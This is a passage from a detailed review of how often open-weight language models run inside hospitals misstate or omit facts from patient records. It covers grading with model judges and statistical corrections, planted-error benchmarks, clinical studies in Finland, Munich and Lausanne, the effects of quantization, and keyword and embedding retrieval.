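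But the relaxed rules also accept statements about things that didn't happen. The same note describes the patient as "in no acute distress", and the judge accepted this as a standard phrase for someone with normal vital signs, though nobody measures vital signs in the transcript. The judge also accepted a plan to consider referral to a specialist because guidelines recommend it, though the doctor never mentioned a referral. The full sentence in the note also includes an endoscopy, which Augnito's own rule against unmentioned procedures should have excluded.

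The note also gives the patient's age as 54, which doesn't appear in the conversation, and changes "smoked for about fifteen years" to "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, but the patient never said how much he smoked.

A doctor who reads "in no acute distress" will assume that a colleague observed this. It therefore seems reasonable to accept inferences for a diagnosis in a note's assessment, where readers expect interpretation, but not for examination findings, history or the agreed plan. Graders could keep the benefits of both approaches by counting stated, inferred and unsupported claims separately.

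The similar averages of 9.1% and 10.4% don't show that the judge was right. Of 100 claims, a judge could flag nine and a doctor ten different ones. Augnito would have to report claim-by-claim agreement to rule this out.

Adding general medical knowledge to the reference can leave even more false statements uncounted. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* counts a term as hallucinated only if it appears neither in the patient's information nor in established medical knowledge. Its example of a hallucination is a model adding diabetes to the history of a patient who has only high blood pressure. Taken literally, though, the formula would not count this error, because every medical knowledge base includes diabetes. An evaluator can use medical knowledge to check whether amoxicillin is safe for people with a penicillin allergy, but needs the patient's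 record to check whether this patient has that allergy.

### Planted errors and natural ones

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and laborious to annotate. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors had to read 12,999 sentences to find 191 false ones. Many researchers therefore plant errors, so they know in advance where each one is. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination tests, warns that results on planted errors may not hold for natural ones, because planted errors reflect the procedure used to make them.

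For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B write false answers to 10,000 questions about medical research. They generally kept a false answer only if at least one of three other models judged it more accurate than the true answer when shown both. The tested models then labelled answers as hallucinated or not, with or without the source text. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are false) and recall (the share of false answers that the model flags).

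| Model (all released by early 2025) | F1 without source | F1 with source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.839 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.515 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.852 |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 0.570 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 0.737 | 0.877 |

Half the answers are presumably false, since each question has one true and one false answer. A program that labelled every answer as hallucinated would then have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.667. Without the source, every open-weight model in the test scored below that. Most scored much higher with the source, which is encouraging for work on patient records, where the source is always available, although the sources in MedHallu are short passages about research rather than records of 78,000 tokens.

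The way Pandit and colleagues selected false answers also affects the comparison. Selection depended on fooling three models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so the test is unusually hard for those two.

The planted errors are also quite different from those in real notes. Invented evidence makes up only 0.5% of MedHallu, while fabrications were 43% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues' doctors found, though the two categories don't match exactly. About 76% of MedHallu's errors are misunderstandings of the question. In the paper's example, the question is whether vitamin C helps patients with sepsis survive, and the answer is that it is water-soluble, which is true but irrelevant. MedHallu also counts incomplete answers as hallucinations, and these were the hardest to spot. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 54% of them, compared with 76.6% of the invented evidence.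 *Medmarks*, a collection of medical tests from May 2026, still includes MedHallu.

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make errors when a question is designed to prompt them, whereas MedHallu tests whether models recognise errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote medical conversations and wrote questions about published case reports, putting a trap in each. For example, one question was about how a tumour's "CRHI" should guide treatment, although no such index exists. Sixty physicians checked the traps and the grading criteria, of which there were about four per question. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model failed, as judged by DeepSeek-R1.

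Claude 4 Sonnet, a hosted model, had the lowest rate at 29.1%. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 reached 38.8%, Llama 4 Scout 57.5% and Qwen3-235B 59.0%. All of these models date from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 graded its own answers, which may have lowered its rate.

Some of the failures are omissions. The CRHI question has three criteria, one of which requires the model to discuss kidney function. A model that correctly rejects the invented index but doesn't mention the kidneys fails that criterion and gets a hallucination rate of 33%. The measure also ignores severity, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

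Every question was a trap, so the 59.0% doesn't mean that Qwen3-235B gets most medical questions wrong. Trap questions are useful for comparing models and for finding weaknesses that matter in practice, since doctors sometimes ask about a test that a patient never had. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* cites research in which models responded in detail to invented clinical information in up to 82% of cases. Only 2 of the 11 studies in that review measured hallucination.

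Tests with planted errors also make detectors look more useful than they are, because the tests contain so many errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false sentences and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If half the sentences are false, 80% of its warnings are correct. At Asgari and colleagues' rate, 10,000 sentences would contain 147 false ones. The detector would flag 118 of these along with 1,971 true sentences, so fewer than 6% of its warnings would be correct.

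### Model judges and how to correct them

Because clinicians are expensive, a model judge often does the grading. It makes two kinds of mistakes, rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. The true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If p is the model's true accuracy, the judge will report

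observed accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. This judge would score a model that is right 60% of the time at 66% (0.54 + 0.12), and one that is right 90% of the time at 84%. It overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it, so the real gap of 30 points between these two models shrinks to 18.

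Liao and colleagues applied this correction to the EHRNoteQA results for BioMistral and four other small models. They estimated the two rates for GPT-4o, which they used as the judge, by having three medical students grade 100 of BioMistral's answers and treating the majority grade as correct.

The students often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.287, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One student, a first-year with no clinical experience, graded more strictly than the other two. The three students agreed with the majority on 89, 87 and 80 of the 100 answers. Only one student can dissent from a majority of three, so they must have split on 44 answers (11 + 13 + 20).

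GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 94 answers, more than any of the students did. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed on at least 85, so 94 is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o's kappa against the majority, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.75. This is still good, but the majority verdict itself is uncertain for nearly half the answers.

The table that Liao and colleagues used for the correction can be read in two ways because its labels are unclear. GPT-4o and the students both accepted 83 answers and both rejected 11 (the table has 2 here, but the totals require 11). They disagreed on the other six. One accepted four of these and the other accepted two, but the labels don't make clear which was which. If the students accepted the four, they accepted 87 answers in total, so GPT-4o's TPR is 83/87, or 0.954, and its FPR is 2/13, or 0.154. If GPT-4o accepted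 the four, the students accepted 85 in total, so its TPR is 83/85, or 0.976, and its FPR is 4/15, or 0.267. The correction changes an observed accuracy of 90% to 93.2% with the first pair of rates and to 89.2% with the second.

Liao and colleagues used 0.954 and 0.154. The choice matters most for the weakest model.

| Accuracy on EHRNoteQA | Observed | Published correction (0.954, 0.154) | Alternative (0.976, 0.267) |
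|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 48.1% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 76.9% | 76.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 91.6% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |

Neither reading fits the sample described in the paper. Liao and colleagues write that they drew 63 answers that GPT-4o had accepted and 37 that it had rejected, to match its acceptance rate on the full set. In the table, GPT-4o accepted either 85 or 87. The table must therefore come from different answers or different verdicts, and they don't explain which. BioMistral's observed accuracy on the same questions also varies, from 63.8% when the researchers collected its errors to 53.8% in this comparison.

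Even with the right table, 100 answers would be too few for a precise correction, because only 13 to 15 of them were wrong. Two accepted out of 13 is compatible with a true FPR anywhere from about 4% to 42%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of the corrected accuracy that takes this into account:

√[ observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − p)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + p² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)

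Here n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people also graded. For BioMistral, with n = 962, m₀ = 13 and m₁ = 87, this gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either side of 48.1%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 13 wrong answers. The published margin of 5 points is much too narrow to represent the full uncertainty. Having people grade more wrong answers would reduce that uncertainty, but having GPT-4o grade thousands more answers would barely change it.

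The correction also assumes that GPT-4o is equally reliable at grading all five models, but the students graded only BioMistral's answers. GPT-4o's FPR could well be higher for Qwen3-8B if a better model's mistakes are harder to notice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's reliability can differ greatly between the models it grades. On biology exam questions, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight judge that a hospital could run itself, had a TPR − FPR of 0.53 for answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions, the two values were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64.

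The correction divides by this difference, so a small mismatch between models can cause a large error in the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the result appeared highly certain. To compare two local models fairly, a hospital would need clinicians to grade a sample of answers from each.

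## Error rates of locally run models on real records

On real hospital records, open-weight models make few errors when a doctor asks for one recorded fact, but many more when they write a summary or judge what the facts mean. The best model in a Finnish test made clinically significant errors in 2.9% of its answers, while small models summarising American discharge reports averaged between one and three false statements per summary.

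### Answering one question

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on single questions about the records of 183 patients from the Pirkanmaa region of Finland who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. An oncologist answered up to 21 set questions about each patient, such as the year of the first diagnosis or which breast the tumour was in. Every answer was a number or a category, and the instructions to the models listed the permitted answers, including "unknown". The models ran offline on two 80 GB graphics cards.

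Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, did best. An automatic grader accepted 95.3% of its 1,664 answers. An oncologist reviewed the 78 rejected answers and found that 15 were correct, 15 had unimportant errors and 48 (2.9% of all answers) had clinically significant errors. The real share of answers with clinically significant errors may be higher, because nobody reviewed the 1,586 answers that the grader accepted.

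Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked every question in two wordings. For 16 of the 1,664 questions (0.96%), Llama answered one wording correctly and made a clinically significant error on the other. The 0.96% figure in the study's abstract counts only these cases, so it is not the overall rate of clinically significant errors.

The questions were also easier than a random sample would be. The oncologist answered 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer 87.4% of the time. The researchers dropped the 242 questions where the two answers differed. This was reasonable because those questions had no reliable reference answer, but it removed the cases where the record was hardest to interpret.

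Models did well on facts that a pathology report states outright, such as the type of tumour. Their accuracy varied most, from 4.7% to 98.7%, when they had to determine whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery, which requires comparing dates.

When small models fail at simple retrieval, they mostly omit the fact rather than get it wrong. Llama-3.1-8B was nearly perfect in the dinosaur test from *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) found the colour in 86.5% of the letters that contained it, and its medical version, Meditron3-Phi4, found it in 61.4%, but neither ever gave a wrong colour.

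### Listing findings

Radiologists in Munich tested a longer task on German imaging reports from 65 patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system (Prucker, Bressem and colleagues, 2025, *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Structured Lymphoma Progression Reports from Cross-sectional Imaging*). They asked two models to list every lymph node region and organ that the disease had reached. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. Each model processed every patient's reports three times, giving 195 outputs per model, and two radiology residents checked the outputs against the original reports.

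All the errors in the lists were omissions, and neither model invented an affected site. The published error rates are low, at 2.9% for node regions and 1.5% for organs with Llama 3.3, and 1.3% and 0.6% with Llama 4 Scout.

However, the denominators of these rates include every healthy region that a model correctly left off the list, while a doctor preparing a treatment meeting needs to know how much of the disease the list leaves out. The study's patient table names 13 node regions, so 195 outputs contain 2,535 decisions, and Llama 3.3's 2.9% omission rate amounts to about 73 omissions. The table shows only 121 affected node regions among the 65 patients, or 363 over three runs. Llama 3.3 therefore missed about 20% of the affected node regions, and the same calculation gives about 20% for affected organs. Llama 4 Scout missed about 9% of the affected node regions and 8% of the affected organs.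 These are estimates, but the same denominators reproduce the published error totals for both models (150 and 64).

Smaller models did worse on a related task in Lausanne. Researchers gave them 400 oncology discharge letters and asked which of 12 kinds of immune-related side effects the patients had during cancer treatment. Phi-4 had the highest F1 score, at 0.35. The models had to distinguish these side effects from existing conditions, such as diabetes that a patient had had for years before treatment. The score gives rare side effects the same weight as common ones, so a few errors on a rare one can lower it considerably.

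### Removing names and inventing text

In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models remove names, dates and telephone numbers from records. They used 3,650 English records from Oxford hospitals, mostly short radiology and pathology reports. The models only had to return the same text without those details, but Gemma 7B, a model from early 2024, invented text in all the outputs that the researchers examined. It added an injury from a month earlier, treatment recommendations and an appointment for the next day.

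Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) added long strings of punctuation or comments about the task when the instructions contained five or fewer worked examples. The researchers saw no such additions with ten examples, but they judged this by reading outputs and give no percentage. They also count comments such as "this text does not contain explicit identifiers" as hallucinations, although such comments don't misstate anything about the patient's health.

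The small models also deleted far too much. At its best setting, Llama 3 8B removed 99% of the identifiers, but only 7.7% of what it removed was an identifier. The deleted text included diagnoses and symptoms as well as names. A researcher who later used those records would be working with serious omissions, even if the model had invented nothing.

At a hospital in Lausanne, six models were tested on finding identifiers in 3,687 French documents, and none had an F1 score above 0.34. A version of RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that labels words instead of writing text, scored 0.94 after fine-tuning on 3,010 of the hospital's documents. Meditron3-8B gave the name "John Doe" for every document. Five of the six models scored 0 on names, even though some of them found dates with an F1 of about 0.9. Names aren't that much harder to find than dates, so the instructions or the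 required output format probably contributed to the zeros.

### Summaries and translations

*Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* counts the false statements in summaries by seven small models. Each model summarised 100 discharge reports from MIMIC-IV in plain English for the patient, with a limit of 1,000 characters per summary. The table's totals include both statements that the source didn't support and statements it contradicted. GPT-4 judged whether each summary fully covered the follow-up the patient needed, such as a repeat blood test.

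| Model in *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* | False statements in 100 summaries | Average length in characters | False statements per 1,000 characters | Follow-up fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 621 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 112 | 674 | 1.7 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 122 | 778 | 1.6 | 51% |
| LLaVA 7B | 122 | 993 | 1.2 | 53% |
| MistralLite 7B | 129 | 1,400 | 0.9 | 49% |
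| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 148 | 1,010 | 1.5 | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 261 | 1,695 | 1.5 | 55% |

Phi-3 made the most false statements, and the researchers single it out as unreliable for that reason, but it made about as many per 1,000 characters as Gemma 2. Its summaries were almost three times as long. Phi-3 also covered follow-up best, and the two models with the shortest summaries covered it worst. Choosing a model only for having the fewest hallucinations would therefore favor one that usually leaves out part of the follow-up.

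These rates are much higher than the average of 0.42 hallucinations per note that Asgari and colleagues found with GPT-4. The models are weaker, but the data may also contribute. MIMIC-IV has gaps where its creators removed identifying details. When Qwen2.5 called a patient 45 years old, the age was missing from the source. A hospital's own records would normally include it. The request for plain language also encourages explanations that the source doesn't contain. The paper doesn't identify who counted the false statements, so it is hard to know how strictly they treated such additions.

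In Lausanne, four clinicians checked English translations of 20 French discharge letters, each taking a different set. They found hallucinations in none of the translations by Mistral Small 24B, one each by Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3 10B, two each by Phi-4 and Meditron3-8B, and 11 by Meditron3-Phi4. The study reports the last figure as 55%, but it also gives an average score of 0.61, which fits 11 out of 18, so two letters may have gone unrated. Twenty letters are too few to show that Mistral Small is safe, because a model that hallucinated in 10% of translations would still have about a 12% chance of producing 20 without a hallucination.

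The Lausanne researchers couldn't get clinicians to read the models' summaries of 40 other letters, so they measured how many words each summary shared with a reference text. The scores were low, between 0.107 and 0.169 out of 1 after a deduction for excess length. This measure can't detect a wrong dose in an otherwise similar sentence. Two clinicians did rate versions of 14 letters simplified for patients. They were neutral to satisfied about the accuracy of the diagnoses, but rated the treatment plans and the instructions to patients below neutral.

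### Diagnosis and advice

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study published in November 2026, compared two DeepSeek models with five versions of OpenAI's closed models on 50 records from 10 hospitals. Two physicians from the relevant specialty graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. Within this one set of records, accuracy fell as the task required more judgement.

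| Share fully correct in Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o with reasoning, through Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts (300 answers) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Summarising (200 answers) | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| Drawing inferences (100 answers) | 85% | 87% |
| Diagnosing from the admission note (47 cases) | 64% | 64% |

DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the best closed model in the test. The models' summaries often left out an abnormal value, such as a blood pressure of 160/100, or listed a normal heart rate as a symptom. Most diagnoses that weren't fully correct were partly correct. Of these, 49% left out a condition and 32% went further than the evidence supported. The physicians attributed none of the completely wrong diagnoses to invented details about the patient.

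The "true hallucination rates" of 38.6% to 73% in the abstract come from a separate experiment, in which Yang and colleagues asked the models to write health disinformation, for example that smoking is good for you, and to support it with journal references. The rates are the share of references that didn't exist. DeepSeek-V3 invented 73 of its 100 references. These rates are a good reason to check any literature a model cites, but they don't measure how often the model misreads a patient's record.

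The DeepSeek results also come from its public website rather than a local deployment. The researchers translated the records from Chinese into English before entering them there in early 2025. A hospital that runs a compressed copy on the original Chinese text could get different results.

The Munich models also had to judge the stage of each lymphoma and its response to treatment, using criteria in the instructions. Prucker and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 got 60% of the stages and 65% of the responses right, and that Llama 4 Scout got 85% and 88% right. Their error analysis contradicts these figures, giving error rates for stage and response of only 7.2% and 20.5% for Llama 3.3, and 4.6% and 7.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The lower error rates fit the published total of 150 errors for Llama 3.3 much better, because accuracies of 60% and 65% would mean about 146 errors in stage and response,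 leaving only four for all the sites it missed.

Llama 4 Scout did better than Llama 3.3 on both sets of figures. The difference matters clinically because 8.7% of Llama 3.3's outputs stated that the cancer had completely disappeared when some of it remained, compared with 2.1% of Llama 4 Scout's.

In Lausanne, three clinicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans that the six small models proposed for 10 neurology patients. No model reached "satisfied" on any criterion, and most ratings fell between "dissatisfied" and "neutral". A sample of 10 patients is large enough to show that the advice was poor but too small to rank the models.

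### Why the rates differ so much

Differences between models explain only part of the range. Three of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and its results vary almost as widely as those of all the models together.

| Task for Llama-3.1-8B | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact in a French letter | *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* | F1 of 0.998 |
| Answer a set question about a Finnish record | Saukkoriipi and colleagues | 79.9% correct |
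| Translate a French letter into English | *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* | Hallucination in 1 of 20 |
| Summarise an English discharge report | *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* | 1.1 false statements per summary |
| List treatment side effects in a French letter | *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* | F1 of 0.21 |

The error rates for summaries and single questions may be closer than they look. A summary of 674 characters might contain ten claims. With 1.1 false statements per summary, about 11% of those claims would be false, which is no worse than getting one Finnish question in five wrong. The summary looks less reliable because the model has ten chances to make a mistake instead of one.

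The Finnish models also had more help. They could choose from a list of permitted answers, and the hospital authority had already reduced each record to material relevant to breast cancer. The median record covered 14 years in 1,792 words. A typical MedAlign record has more than 60,000 tokens and covers everything the patient ever saw a doctor about. A hospital that connects the same model to its full records shouldn't expect 95% accuracy.

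### What heavy use shows about errors

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, the university hospital of Louvain in Brussels, routinely uses a local model. Griot and colleagues report that 1,028 doctors, nurses and students held 14,910 conversations with the model, Qwen3-235B, between May and October 2025. They used 36.8% of the conversations to find a specific piece of information, 26.5% to get summaries, 20.7% to write notes and 11.0% to get help with clinical decisions. More than half of the users returned at least once a week.

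Griot and colleagues studied adoption and didn't measure an error rate. User ratings are the closest substitute, but staff sent 20,225 messages and gave only 190 ratings, 100 of them negative. The share of bad answers would be about 0.5% if all the unrated answers were good and 53% if the rated answers were typical. The true figure could lie almost anywhere in between.

The pilot with 28 doctors produced fewer ratings but more detail. Doctors gave omission as the reason for six of the 22 negative ratings and hallucination for only one. In that case, the model had written that doctors were considering palliative care, which wasn't in the record but turned out to be true. One doctor complained that the model had missed a tumour marker measured every three months for years. A doctor who didn't already know about those tests would have had no reason to notice the omission.

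Even responses that users rate positively can contain errors. One doctor gave a thumbs-up while noting that the model had misreported an operation on the patient's eye muscles. Steady use shows that staff find the system worth their time, but they may not notice its mistakes. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, surveyed users of a local system at a hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, about its usability and common uses. A survey of this kind also misses errors that users don't notice.

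### Model size

In the Finnish test, larger models did better up to about 30 billion parameters. Beyond that, size made little difference. Gemma 3 scored 72.6% at 4 billion parameters and 92.7% at 27 billion, while Llama 3.1 scored 79.9% at 8 billion and 95.3% at 70 billion. Qwen3-30B, which uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, scored 95.1%. Its slowest answer took 9 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Llama-3.1-70B.

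A model's training can matter more than its size. Qwen3-4B, from mid-2025, answered 91.1% of questions correctly. It made less than half as many errors as Llama-3.1-8B, which has twice as many parameters. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, got only 50.4% right, and its answers to two wordings of the same question had the same meaning only 43.4% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version got 94.8% right but took up to two and a half minutes per question.

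Size mattered less within the narrower range the Lausanne researchers tested. The 8-billion-parameter Llama found the planted fact most often, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did best on side effects, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small had the fewest hallucinations in translation.

### Storing models in 4 or 8 bits

Saukkoriipi and colleagues also repeated their test with the parameters quantized to 8 and 4 bits.

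| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Peak memory at 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% | 15.0 GB | 10.0 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 72.6% | 22.7 GB | 13.0 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 71.9 GB | 36.0 GB |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 61.8 GB | 20.5 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% | 148.2 GB | 53.6 GB |
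| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% | 148.2 GB | 53.6 GB |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8% | 11.2% | 81.3% | 148.2 GB | 53.6 GB |

Models of 27 to 32 billion parameters lost at most one point at 4 bits, but several others lost far more. The error rate of Llama-3.3-70B tripled, from 5.1% to 15.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped by 7.3 points. Kurt measured a loss of only a third of a point for Llama-3.1-8B on general benchmarks, but the two tests used different 4-bit formats, and small errors may also matter more on Finnish patient records than on general English questions. Saukkoriipi and colleagues fairly describe the loss at 4 bits as modest for most models, but a hospital needs to know the loss for the model it uses.

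The three 70-billion-parameter models in the table did much worse at 8 bits than at 4 bits. Coarser parameters can't explain this, because 8-bit storage should keep them closer to their original values. The software is a more likely cause. The researchers used bitsandbytes, whose 8-bit mode also rounds the vectors that pass through the model, while its 4-bit mode doesn't. Other programs handle 8 bits differently, so these results don't justify avoiding 8-bit storage in general, but they are a good reason to test the exact combination of model and software before anyone uses it on patients.

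Based on the table, Qwen3-30B at 4 bits is a fairly clear choice for a hospital with one 24 GB card. It fits on the card and gets 94.1% right, compared with 91.1% for Qwen3-4B and 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both at 16 bits.

That answer holds only for records of moderate length. The longest had 26,739 tokens, and the accuracy figures combine short and long records. They can't show whether compression does more harm at 78,000 tokens, where the model has to find a fact among much more competing text. The researchers also compressed only the parameters, not the keys and values.

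### Long and cut-off records

Accuracy fell as the Finnish records got longer. Between the shortest and the longest quarter, Llama-3.1-70B went from 96.4% to 93.8% and Qwen3-30B from 96.3% to 94.7%. With about 416 questions in each quarter, these drops could be due to chance, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's drop from 61.3% to 40.6% is too large for that. The longer records belonged to different patients with different questions, so length may not be the only cause.

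Two models adapted to Finnish could read only 8,192 tokens. The larger, Llama-Poro-2-70B, got 92.6% right in the shortest quarter of records and 6.2% in the longest, where the records exceeded its limit. The model probably stopped producing usable answers when the input became too long. Missing text alone does not explain a score of 6.2%, since a simple program that only searched for matching words got 45.4% right overall. GPT-4's result on MedAlign is a better guide to how much accuracy falls when a record is cut off. Across all 303 questions, its accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.8% when its context window was reduced from 32,000 to 2,048 tokens.

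In everyday use, text can go missing before it reaches the model. The Brussels system adds documents only up to a fixed limit and includes at most the 10 most recent ones from other hospitals. During the pilot, doctors complained that it missed pathology results or a patient's earlier cancer treatment. In at least one case, the hospital's software hadn't indexed the pathology results correctly, so a better model wouldn't have prevented the omission.

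### Languages other than English

The Finnish results show that a large general model can read clinical notes in a language with fairly few speakers. Special training in Finnish didn't help. The Finnish-trained Llama-Poro-2-8B got 70.2% right on the records short enough to fit its context window, while Llama-3.1-8B got 79.9% right on all the records.

Finnish text takes up more of the context window than English text of the same length. The longest Finnish record had 51,007 characters and 26,739 tokens, or about 1.9 characters per token if both figures describe the same text. The English records in MedAlign average 3.4 characters per token. At those rates, a window of 8,192 tokens holds about 16,000 characters of Finnish or 28,000 of English.

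In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 detected 89% of the errors in a test set of Chinese radiology reports and 94% in a set of English ones. The Chinese reports contained ambiguous abbreviations and often left out measure words, which could explain the gap. But the two sets also had different reports and different errors, so language may not be the reason. Language may not explain the poor results in Lausanne either, since nobody gave those models the same letters in English. To measure the effect of language, researchers would have to translate a set of records, check the translations and ask the models the same questions about both versions.

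### How old the tested models are

The newest models in these hospital tests, the two Qwen3 models in the Finnish study, date from mid-2025 and were about a year and a half old by December 2026. Llama 3.1 was almost two and a half years old by then, and Gemma 7B, which hallucinated appointments in the Oxford test, was nearly three. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public closed models. None of the hospital studies tested a model close to that level.

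Most hospitals can't run the largest models, so progress among small ones matters more to them. Qwen3-4B made fewer than half as many errors as a model twice its size from a year earlier, so current small models probably answer simple questions better than the published rates suggest. It is less clear how much summaries and advice have improved, because the hospital studies of those tasks tested only one generation of small models.

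## Choosing what the model reads

Most records are too long for a small local model, so it can receive only selected parts. In retrieval, software searches the record for passages relevant to the question and gives the model only those. The main risk, as *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2026) points out, is that even the best model can't recover a document the search missed.

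### Keyword search

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The usual formula, BM25, calculates a score for each question word and adds the scores up:

rarity × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. Rarity is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In the invented record, "penicillin" occurs in one of the four entries and has a rarity of 1.20, while "lisinopril" occurs in two and has a rarity of 0.69. Each repeat of a word adds less to its score than the one before. With those values of k and b, a second mention in a passage of average length raises the word's score by 38%, and further mentions can never raise it above 2.2 times the score for a single mention.

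The method works well when the doctor and the record use the same words. If the doctor asks, "Which drug does the patient take for blood pressure?", the search finds the June 2022 entry, which contains "blood pressure" and names lisinopril. It misses the January 2024 entry, in which a doctor replaced lisinopril with amlodipine, because that entry shares no words with the question. A model that receives only the 2022 entry will answer "lisinopril". That answer is faithful to the text the model received but contradicts the full record, so the search caused the hallucination.

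Adding synonyms to the search solves only part of this problem. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* (Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes CLEAR, a system in which a language model first marks the medical terms in the notes. CLEAR then selects the terms relevant to the question, adds synonyms and retrieves about 150 words on either side of each match. When the researchers skipped the marking step and searched only for synonyms from a medical vocabulary and GPT-4, the average F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.86. The synonyms were nearly enough for some questions, such as whether a patient was unemployed, but F1 fell by 0.40 for substance use disorder, which doctors evidently describe in many ways that the synonym lists don't cover.

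### Search by meaning and reranking

Search by meaning can find passages that share no words with the question. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a study of early sepsis prediction, used it with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, to search patients' notes for signs and symptoms. The software cuts the notes into chunks, and a small embedding model turns each chunk and the question into vectors. The software then gives the language model the chunks whose vectors are most similar to the question's. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

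This kind of search could connect "blood pressure" with amlodipine, but it can lose facts in other ways. One vector represents a whole chunk, so a single line about an allergy may hardly affect the vector of a long note about kidney disease. "Penicillin allergy" and "no known allergies" mean opposite things but may well have similar vectors because they are about the same topic.

A cut in the wrong place can also separate a drug from the word "stopped". Vithanage, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes*, built the same retrieval design for Llama-3.1-8B in two software libraries, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They tested both versions on notes from Australian nursing homes, though the retrieval step searched a file of definitions and labelled phrases, not the residents' records. Accuracy was 47% lower with LlamaIndex when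 the instructions included three worked examples, but only 12% lower with no examples or with five. They attribute the 47% gap partly to how LlamaIndex cuts up text. That alone can't easily explain why the gap changed with the number of examples, but the result is a good reason to test a library's default settings before relying on them.

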